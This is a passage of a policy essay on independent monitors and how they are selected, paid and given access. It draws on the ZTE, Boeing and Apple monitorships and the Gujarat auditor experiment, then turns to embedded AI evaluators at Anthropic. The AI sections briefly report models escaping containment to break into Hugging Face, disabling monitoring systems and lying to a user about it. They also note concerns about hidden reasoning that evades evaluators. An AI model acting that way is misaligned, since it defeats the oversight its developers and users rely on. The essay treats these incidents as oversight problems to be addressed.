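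5. A standing committee of four votes on the recommendation. Its members are the division's principal deputy, the deputy who supervises the section, the section's chief and an ethics official, who must certify that the candidate and the process meet the ethics rules.
6. The head of the division records agreement or disagreement but may not choose or veto a candidate alone.
7. The Deputy Attorney General's office approves or rejects the candidate. After a rejection, the prosecutors return to the remaining names or ask the company for more.

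The procedure would have made the Ashcroft appointment very difficult, because several people now have to put their reasons in writing. It does much less to limit a company's influence, because the reviewers normally see only the names the company has sent. They also know which candidate the company prefers, and Galeotti does not say how they should interpret that. They could treat the preference as a warning, or accept that candidate as the easiest way to finish on time.

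The conflict certificate covers the company, its affiliates and its people, but not its outside lawyers, who often help compile the shortlist and may have another monitorship to offer later. It also leaves out competitors and large customers, although a monitor of export or security rules will see information that both would like to have. Committee members are not required to have technical knowledge. The Deputy Attorney General, a political appointee, can still reject a candidate for reasons unrelated to merit, as Ross did.

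### ZTE's court-appointed monitor

Under the plea agreement that ZTE and the Justice Department took to court in March 2017, ZTE would propose candidates for monitor and the department would choose one, as was usual. Judge Ed Kinkeade had the agreement rewritten before he would accept it. According to *U.S. experts resign from monitoring China’s ZTE Corp* (Freifeld, 2017), the new version named James Stanton, a Dallas lawyer, as monitor. It no longer mentioned the qualifications and experience a monitor needed, and one paragraph replaced "independent third-party" with "judicial adjunct". *ZTE Update* (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) adds that the court, not the department, would now write the monitor's work plan, receive his reports and settle disputes.

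Stanton practised civil and personal injury law, had briefly been a state judge, and had no background in export controls. He had known Kinkeade for more than ten years and had dedicated a 2016 book to him, calling him his mentor. Freifeld's sources said that ZTE and the prosecutors felt they had to agree because they had already negotiated the plea and the temporary licence that let ZTE buy American parts was about to expire.

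In June 2017 Stanton hired two firms of expert consultants, Guidepost Solutions and Larkin Trade International. Both had left by late August after clashing with him over his approach. One source said he had at first restricted their access to ZTE's documents and officials, though Freifeld could not establish exactly why they left. Stanton then turned to Ernst & Young, which had been ZTE's auditor since 2004, throughout the years of illegal shipments to Iran. A company's auditor earns regular fees from it and may be reluctant to find problems that it missed earlier.

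In his final order in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Judge Kinkeade of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas credits Stanton's team with catching ZTE's lie about disciplining its employees. BIS says its own request for pay records exposed the lie. Both may be right, because Stanton's first report was due in January 2018, shortly before BIS made the request, and could have prompted it.

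In October 2018 Kinkeade accepted an agreement that added two years to ZTE's probation. He also gave Stanton powers in line with those of the Commerce Department's monitor, according to Strumpf (2018) in *U.S. Judge Orders China’s ZTE to Two More Years of Monitoring*. Stanton and Howard then both checked ZTE's export compliance, working independently but with overlapping tasks, according to Torres (2022) in *ZTE’s Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close*.

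Kinkeade wrote that ZTE cooperated better after the extension and that Stanton could audit its businesses around the world. By 2022 Stanton's team included former government investigators and export specialists, so the lack of expertise was worst at the beginning. Cooperation declined again around March 2021, when a grand jury in Georgia indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. ZTE did not tell the court about the indictment. Stanton meanwhile reported that ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at all its subsidiaries, had failed to correct improper exports of controlled items, and relied on compliance software that was untested or flawed.

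Those three findings were central to his mandate, but prosecutors did not pursue them. At a hearing in February 2022, the Justice Department told Kinkeade that the area of law was complicated, that the department was not in a position to prove the violations, and that Howard was the right person to review them. The department had not chosen Stanton or approved his work plan, which may partly explain why it was unwilling to build a case on his work.

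That left the visa scheme. On 22 March 2022 Kinkeade found the allegation true but did not revoke the probation, which then ended. Torres reports that he found no violation, but the order shows that he did. One of his reasons for not revoking the probation was that it was an open question whether a court could punish a company further once it had served five years of probation and paid the maximum fine. He summed up ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes". He also praised the "excellent work" of the monitor's team and wrote that ZTE would not have made much progress without it. This may well be true, but Kinkeade had appointed the monitor himself.

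Hardly anyone else can make that assessment. The page numbers stamped on the order run past 24,400, but the court sealed nearly all the filings and hearings without explanation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. ZTE Corporation*. In June 2022 Dow Jones and Reuters asked the court to unseal the file, arguing in part that the public could not otherwise judge whether Stanton's appointment had been fair.

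### Boeing's missing monitor

In 2024, by contrast, the parties before Judge Reed O'Connor, who sits in the same Texas district as Kinkeade, offered the court almost no role in choosing the monitor. Boeing had settled a criminal fraud charge in 2021 over its dealings with safety regulators before two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. That settlement did not include a monitor. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. The department would select the monitor with Boeing's input and receive the monitor's reports.

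O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, largely because of these terms. One clause required the department to follow its diversity and inclusion policy when choosing the monitor, and he objected that race might influence the decision. He also objected that the deal gave the court only a marginal role in choosing and supervising the monitor. Relatives of the crash victims had asked for the court to have a larger role.

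Boeing ended up with less oversight than its plea deal would have imposed. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped the guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would hire an independent compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. When Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November, he wrote that he disagreed with the department's decision but lacked the authority to refuse it. He noted that the government had once thought Boeing's failures serious enough to justify an independent monitor, but now trusted the company to fix them with a consultant it chose itself.

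The change of administration probably mattered more than O'Connor's objections, given how far the department had turned against monitors by then. But the rejection reopened the settlement and gave Boeing a chance to negotiate better terms. In his memo of the same month, Galeotti also tells both sides not to discriminate unlawfully in proposing or selecting candidates, which addresses one of O'Connor's objections. The memo does not address the other, since its procedure gives judges no role.

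### Lawyers and engineers

Larence counted 42 monitors in 48 agreements between 1993 and September 2009. At least 23 had worked for the Justice Department, eight of them in the office or division that oversaw their case. On average, they had left the department 13 years before becoming monitors, though five had left within the previous three years. Only four of the 42 were consulting or technical firms.

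Companies are partly responsible for the selection of monitors with Justice Department backgrounds. Of the 13 companies Larence interviewed, five that had taken part in the selection said they had looked specifically for Justice Department experience, along with knowledge of the law they had broken. Former prosecutors also know how to question witnesses and put together a record that will stand up in court. Five of the 13 worried that ties to the department could impair a monitor's impartiality, although none could give an example from its own case.

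Monitoring compliance with export and security rules also requires skills beyond law. A lawyer can check that ZTE classified a network card before shipping it, but it takes an engineer to see that the classification is wrong because somebody misdescribed the card's encryption. Morford acknowledged in 2008 that accountants, technical or scientific experts and compliance specialists might suit some cases better than lawyers. Root Martinez, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommends teams that combine legal knowledge with expertise in the industry, risk management and organisational behaviour.

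ZTE's criminal monitorship shows that appointing a lawyer with experts on call is not enough. Guidepost and Larkin had the knowledge that Stanton lacked, but he controlled what they could see. After they left, he replaced them with a firm that had a conflict of interest. Experts need to be part of the original appointment, with their own right of access to the company. If an expert resigns, the government should hear the reasons directly from them.

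Technical experts can also be harder to clear of conflicts than lawyers. A former prosecutor may never have dealt with the telecoms industry, whereas most people who understand network equipment well have worked for a manufacturer, one of its suppliers or a rival. An agency that rules out any past connection may end up with someone who cannot do the work, or with nobody for 15 months. Allowing the team's specialists some old, minor ties, as long as they are disclosed, and applying the strictest rules to the lead monitor and whoever signs the findings is more practical.

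### A selection procedure

The steps below suit a settlement over export or security rules. Like the Justice Department's procedure, they require a written record, but the company does not draw up the shortlist.

1. Before signing the settlement, the agency lists the skills that the whole team needs, such as product classification, the relevant engineering, security testing and languages.
2. The agency advertises the position and accepts applications from anyone. The company may suggest names, but it may not rank them or meet candidates before the decision.
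3. A panel made up of an enforcement official, an ethics officer and a technical specialist from another agency interviews the applicants and their key experts.
4. The company sees the shortlist and has ten working days to object in writing, for example because a candidate has worked for a competitor. The panel must answer each objection but need not accept it.
5. If more than one candidate meets the standard, the agency chooses among them by lot. This protects against favouritism by officials as well as lobbying by the company, and it works even with two names.
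6. Where the settlement needs a judge's approval, the judge may reject the candidate for stated reasons but may not substitute another. The parties agree on this role before they sign.
7. The agency publishes the name, the reasons for the choice and a summary of any ties it has decided to accept. An official who overrules the panel must publish reasons too.
8. The same rules apply to a replacement monitor and to every expert or firm that joins the team later.

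The panel should put the following questions to each candidate, to the candidate's firm and to every expert on the team, and should check the answers against public records:

- What work have you done in the past five years for the company, its affiliates, its main shareholders or its outside lawyers, and what did they pay you?
- Do you or your close relatives own shares in the company, a competitor or a major customer?
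- Who suggested that you apply? Have the company's lawyers ever recommended you for a monitorship or other work?
- Which officials or judges involved in this case have you worked with, taught, employed or learned from?
- Do you represent anyone else before the agency that is choosing the monitor?
- Has anyone discussed future work with you, at the company or elsewhere in its industry?
- Who among your other clients would benefit from what you will learn here, and how will you keep it from them?
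- Has anyone on your team audited, certified or advised on the systems that you would be testing?
- Which members of your team would need an export licence to see the company's technology?
- What share of your income, or of your firm's, would this appointment provide?

The panel should not ask about party membership or past political statements, and officials who learn of them by other means should not use them to reject a candidate.

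## Paying the monitor

BIS gave ZTE no say in choosing Howard, but ZTE pays him. Whether such an arrangement tempts a monitor to hide a violation depends on what the monitor would gain and lose by hiding it.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a monitor finds a violation that the company wants to hide from the government. Let R be the profit the monitor would lose by upsetting the company, such as profit from the remaining fees and any consulting work for it. Let q be the chance that someone later discovers the concealment, and L what the monitor would then lose, including fines, future appointments and other clients. A monitor who cares only about money conceals the violation when R is greater than q × L.

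Suppose a monitor gains $30 million (R) by concealing and loses $100 million (L) if the concealment is detected. If the chance of detection (q) is 10%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the monitor conceals. At 40%, the expected loss is $40 million, so the monitor reports. The break-even chance of detection is R divided by L, which is 30% here.

The contract's terms can change these numbers. Suppose that $12 million of R is the monitor's own remaining fee and $18 million is consulting work that the company buys from the monitor's firm. If only the government can dismiss the monitor, and a bank pays the fee out of money deposited in advance, the company no longer controls the $12 million and the break-even chance falls to 18%. If the mandate instead bars the firm from other work for the company, it falls to 12%. With both terms, R is zero, and even a small chance of detection makes it better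 to report. A ban on later employment also lowers R, which includes any future salary.

Raising q costs money because someone has to repeat part of the monitor's work. L is limited because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, and very heavy penalties would also put off good candidates.

The model assumes that the monitor recognises the violation and then decides whether to report it. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that people who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try. A monitor in that position may sincerely conclude that the violation was a minor mistake, and a larger fine will not change that. The model also ignores the cost of looking for violations. A monitor who saves money by doing few tests will find little to conceal.

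The model also treats a monitoring firm as a single person. In practice, the partner who looks after a client may lose a bonus if the client leaves, while the whole firm bears most of the damage from a scandal, so concealing a violation can be in the partner's interest even when it is not in the firm's. The model also covers only concealment, but a monitor who bills by the hour may be tempted to exaggerate problems to prolong the work. Since some monitors will report a violation whatever the personal consequences, the model is more useful for comparing contracts than for predicting what a particular person will do.

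### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on these incentives comes from a two-year field experiment among polluting factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996 the state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, an audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants and auditors told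 the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300, and plants in the study reported paying 24,000 on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers began with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half to a new system. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained: 233 in the treatment group and 240 that continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts, each of which affects the model above.

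| Change for the treatment group | Detail | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor | Lowers R, since leniency no longer wins work |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the auditor reported | Lowers R, and raises L because a well-paid auditor has more to lose |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks | Raises q |
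| Pay for accuracy, second year only | 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter | Raises L |

In the control group, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. The pattern is clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 93% of control plants within the limit, and 73% only just within it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. When the engineering colleges tested, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but high enough to look realistic.

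Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report false compliance, but some false reporting continued. They placed 39% of chimney readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Fifteen audit firms worked at both treatment and control plants during the second year, and they reported higher pollution at the treatment plants. So the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme. A firm's reputation is also a poor guide to its reports, because the firm may behave quite differently under another contract. Adjusting for the true pollution at each plant makes the within-firm estimate less precise, but its size stays similar.

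About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty control plants accounted for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

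The board's penalties probably explain this. It gave closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. For export controls, this suggests that an accurate monitor will have little effect if the agency does not act on the reports, as happened with some of Stanton's findings about ZTE.

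### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If pay rose without back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and go on writing false reports. Auditors who faced back-checks but were not randomly assigned would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

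The evidence about the individual parts is weaker. Pay for accuracy began a year after the other parts, and reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at exactly that point. The timing suggests that the pay had an effect, though something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they began to expect back-checks there too.

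The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would pay into such a fund or try to influence it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually start to collude. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

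Later research has mostly looked at related questions. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same team, reports a parallel experiment on government inspections. Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly, because the extra visits, made at random, found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when an auditor had visited the factory before. The study was not an experiment, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. The Gujarat board adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

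### Back-checking a monitor

Many of a monitor's conclusions are harder to retest than a pollution reading. A second engineer can sample the same chimney, but no comparable test exists for a monitor's opinion that managers take export rules seriously. An agency can still recheck a product's classification, a customer's screening or a server's access log. It should draw most of its sample from the items the monitor cleared, since a concealed violation will be among them.

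Suppose the agency retests 20% of the items at random, and a retest exposes a false result four times in five. A monitor who hides one violation then has a 16% chance of being caught, rising to about 29% for two violations and about 41% for three. If the break-even point is 30%, as in the earlier example, the monitor gains by hiding one or two violations but not three. Random retests therefore work best against habitual dishonesty. To deter a monitor from hiding a single serious violation, such as one illegal sale of advanced chips, the agency needs to retest nearly all the most sensitive transactions. It can check the rest at random and reserve some visits for cases where its own information raises doubts.

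The agency also has to hire the back-checkers itself and bar them from monitorships, because a monitor's competitor could gain by finding mistakes, and a friendly firm might go easy on the monitor and expect the same in return. The Gujarat researchers used colleges certified to audit a different class of plant, so the colleges could not take work from the auditors they tested.

### Who sends the money

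Most monitors send their invoices to the company they are checking. The same company can pay through other channels that leave it less control.

| Channel | How it works | What the company can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct invoice | The monitor bills the company | Delay payment, or dispute bills until the monitor does less | The monitor has to keep asking the company for money |
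| Escrow | The company deposits an approved budget with a bank, which pays when the agency approves a bill | Argue about the size of the budget | The company's cash is tied up, and somebody must make it top up the account |
| Levy into a common fund | Every company in the industry pays by a formula, and the fund pays the monitors | Lobby over the formula or the fund's managers | Careful companies pay for careless ones |
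| Government contract | The agency hires and pays the monitor, then charges the company | Contest the charge after the monitor has been paid | The agency needs legal authority and money in advance |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can contract directly with an expert, called a "skilled person", to review a bank, and then recover the cost from the bank. This arrangement separates the monitor from the company most cleanly, because the monitor's client is the government. BIS would probably need a new law to copy it, since US agencies must normally pass money they receive to the Treasury instead of spending it. An agency that pays first may also choose a cheap monitor to protect its own budget.

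A levy on a whole industry suits continuous supervision, and American listed companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors this way. It is less suitable for a monitor imposed on one company in a settlement, because the offender would escape much of the cost if a common fund paid the monitor. A voluntary fund is also weak if two or three companies supply most of the money, because each can threaten to leave.

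In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also consider payment by insurers, which lose money when they underestimate a risk, or by large customers in regulated industries. They do not recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. Insurers are a less natural choice for export controls because they care about losses their policies cover, and the damage when a foreign army obtains a controlled design falls mostly on people who have no policy.

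Escrow is the most practical choice for a single settlement because the parties can create it by contract. It spares the monitor from having to wait for the company to pay him, as the coordinator must under the ZTE agreement. Escrow doesn't prevent other business between the company and the monitor's firm, so the mandate needs a separate ban on that.

### Keeping the bill under control

A company that controls its monitor's payment can use complaints about cost to resist scrutiny, but once it loses that control, nobody else may have much reason to question the bill. Both problems arose in Apple's dispute with its antitrust monitor.

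In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote, in New York, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. That October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review Apple's antitrust compliance for two years at the company's expense. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee. He was not an antitrust specialist, so he brought in a lawyer from another firm at $1,025 an hour. The bill for the first two weeks was $138,432.

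Apple objected to Bromwich's rates and to his early requests to interview directors and senior executives. It asked the court to remove him, arguing in part that hourly pay gave him a personal interest in a long and broad investigation. Cote refused in January 2014 and had a magistrate judge handle further disputes. An appeals court upheld her decision in May 2015, though it criticised Bromwich for submitting evidence in support of the government's side. The monitorship ended on schedule that October. The Justice Department did not ask for an extension, but it complained that Apple had never really cooperated.

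Apple was right about the incentive that hourly pay creates, which almost every law firm has. But Apple complained about hourly pay while also trying to limit whom Bromwich could interview, so the judge could hardly treat the two complaints separately. If the court had approved his rates and a budget before appointing him, Apple would have had a much weaker reason to ask for his removal.

Galeotti's 2025 memo for the Justice Department's Criminal Division requires a cap on monitors' hourly rates. The monitor must also submit a budget with the first work plan, update it before each later phase and get the division's approval for any increase. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year. The cost should be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the profit from it and the company's size and current risk.

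A budget is more useful than a cap on hourly rates, since a monitor with a low rate can work more hours. A cap designed for lawyers could also exclude the best computer security specialists, who can earn more at the companies they would be checking. Profit is a poor measure for export cases because a small sale can do great harm. ZTE's phone shipments to North Korea, for example, cannot have been a large part of its business.

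Khanna and Dickinson's example of plans A and B showed that a fixed fee discourages extra inquiry and full reimbursement encourages too much of it. The agency can combine the two methods by paying a fixed amount for planned tests and keeping a reserve for unexpected inquiries. Payment would then work as follows:

1. Before the appointment, the agency and the candidate agree on rates, a fixed annual fee for listed tests and the size of the reserve. The company may comment.
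2. The company deposits the first year's total in escrow before work begins, and refills the account each quarter.
3. The monitor sends detailed bills to the agency and a shorter version to the company. A detailed bill could reveal whose files the monitor has been reading.
4. The company has ten working days to object. The bank pays in the meantime, and the monitor refunds any amount that the agency disallows.
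5. The agency decides whether to release money from the reserve. If evidence is at risk, it does not have to tell the company why until the inquiry is over.
6. An accountant with no other role in the case checks a sample of the bills each year, and the agency publishes the annual total.
7. The escrow account also pays for back-checks, but the agency hires the people who do them.

### How AI evaluators are funded

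AI developers began admitting embedded evaluators before anyone had settled how to pay them. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC (2026) noted that this left open who would fund the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask before publishing an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

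METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. METR took no payment when OpenAI asked METR staff to help report on how OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software.

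This does not make R zero for METR. AI companies give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, and it needs their permission to see anything that is not public. A company that withdrew access would stop METR from doing much of the work its donors pay for. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Dependence on donors could create the opposite pressure, since alarming results may attract more money than reassuring ones. METR's position is still much stronger than that of a firm that needs the developer's fees to pay its staff.

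Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. Anthropic said it paid directly because the work was urgent, acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding it, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

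In September 2026 a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Tom's Guide, one condition is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* lists others, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

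The companies' replies to Reuters were mainly about control over publication. OpenAI has also said that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. This rule is weaker than the letter's, since a firm could disclose a large consulting contract and keep it. Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees would join it as embedded evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic asked that evaluators own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could hardly meet that standard, but Anthropic placed it in a separate tier of partners.

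Anthropic put SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, outside METR's tier too. SecureBio's rules forbid funding that depends on the results of its work and do not let any AI developer control its research financially. Brundage and colleagues agree that pay must never depend on results, but think this is not enough if the evaluator hopes for another contract.

They also propose limits on ownership and income. A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the audited company, and the rest of the team should disclose theirs. Banning shares for everyone would exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because former employees often own shares that they cannot easily sell while the company is private. Such people could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. For income, they cite a benchmark from other kinds of auditing, where a client threatens a firm's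 independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They suspect that AI auditing may need a higher threshold because there are so few leading developers.

The income test works better for small firms than for large ones. An evaluator with $20 million in annual fees reaches 10% with a single $2 million contract. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so Anthropic could pay it $1 billion and stay far below that limit. The managers who run the joint business group might still care a great deal about keeping Anthropic as a client. For a large firm, it would be better to apply the test to the business unit and to the pay of the partners in charge. It would also be better to combine the test with the open letter's ban on other significant business.

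One proposal for protecting trade secrets would make the income problem worse. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that the parties had discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A small firm that depends on fees could then get most of its income from one client. Applying the restriction to individual staff, with a separate team for each developer, would protect secrets with less harm to the firm's independence.

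Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start approving whatever they are shown. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers. Licensing raises L, because an evaluator that lies can lose its licence. But if developers still choose among the licensed bodies and pay them directly, they still control R, as the plants did with Gujarat's certified auditors. The licensing authority could instead charge developers a fee, pay evaluators from it and assign them at random.

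## Access and working conditions inside the company

Even when a company cannot dismiss or underpay its monitor, it still controls almost everything the monitor sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators of AI models tend to get limited access to the models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. A mandate therefore has to specify which premises, systems and people the monitor can reach, and how quickly the company must respond to requests.

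### What the monitor needs on site

The monitor needs a badge and system accounts that work without anyone's approval. If the monitor has to request each file, the company learns which matter is under suspicion and has time to prepare. The accounts should be read-only, so nobody can blame the monitor for an altered record. The company will still log what the monitor opens, as it does for its own staff, and a manager who reads that log can see what the monitor is investigating. The mandate should restrict access to the log to a few security officers who may not show it to anyone under review.

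Raw logs matter because the people who write summaries may have something to hide. BIS did not learn that ZTE had lied about disciplining its staff until it asked for the pay records. A monitor can also test whether a log is complete, for instance by opening a file at a noted time and checking that the entry appears. At an AI developer, the models may also interfere with the records. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside four developers, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out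 before it answers.

Interviews should be private and, when the monitor chooses, unannounced. A company lawyer in the room can tell managers what each employee said. But an employee caught off guard may misremember, so the monitor should accept written corrections afterwards and let employees bring their own lawyer. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

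METR's team at Anthropic works on hardware that Anthropic supplies, which keeps the company's secrets on machines it controls. But whoever administers a laptop can usually read what its user types, including draft findings. A monitor can solve this by using the company's laptop to read company data and a second one, from the monitor's firm or the government, for notes and messages. Files should pass between them only through a logged transfer, so the company can see that a file has left but not why the monitor wanted it.

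The monitor should not use the company's network to communicate with the government. The monitor and the agency should speak at fixed times, whether or not there is anything to report, because an unexpected call could itself alert the company.

Employees need a way to reach the monitor without management watching, as ZTE's staff can with Howard's team. Contractors and former employees should be able to use it too, and the monitor should not give the company any detail that identifies a caller. Some anonymous reports will come from people with a grudge, so the monitor should look for records that confirm a report before relying on it.

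### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work inside the company. They have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

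Evaluators at Anthropic still have no access to customer data, legally privileged communications or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic fears that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the matter justifies it, after internal approval.

The evaluators have no access to customer data, so they cannot read the conversations in which people misuse a model, though Anthropic could still give them statistics or examples with the names removed. Their lack of access to architecture may be a bigger problem. Some safety researchers worry about new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less of its reasoning down. An evaluator who relies on chains of thought needs to know whether a developer is using such a design, but may not know enough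 to ask. Anthropic also decides when to make an exception. It could reduce the problem by answering a fixed list of questions, such as whether a new model does more unwritten reasoning than the previous one, without disclosing how the model works.

The six have signed binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the six cannot get help with an odd result from the colleague who knows most about it. Such help would be useful because the evidence is often ambiguous. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both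 organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and so far only METR is on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, make narrow inquiries with whatever access the company grants. Those on the middle tier see more, and the tiers also differ in what evaluators may publish. New partners have restricted access until they show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary staff and skills. This precaution is sensible, but it also lets Anthropic give or withhold further access, so an evaluator who hopes to move up has a reason not to annoy the company. An outside body could instead decide on promotion using published criteria.

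Anthropic entered its arrangement with METR voluntarily. BIS can penalise ZTE for obstructing its coordinator, whereas METR's main recourse if its access is reduced is to complain publicly. METR has promised to describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limits in its reports.

### Six people and the bank examiners

Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it with banking supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

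In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He contrasted this with large banks, which get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures that supervisors have refined over decades. Krell also argued that employee-like access brings so many risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results that six people who must read them all and design their own tests will leave something unexamined. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, but called it a pilot and said readers should treat its findings accordingly.

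Krell is right about coverage. If a team can examine only a third of a company's risk areas in depth, and a serious problem is equally likely to be in any of them, the team will miss it two times in three. Evaluators can improve those odds by choosing the riskiest areas, and a good channel for employees' reports helps them choose. METR also concentrates on whether developers could lose control of their models, so its six people have less to cover than the equivalent of a bank examiner would. A general security audit would need many more people.

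Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. But if the developer's own model writes the summaries, evaluators are again relying on something the company controls, and that may itself be under evaluation. They would need to check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

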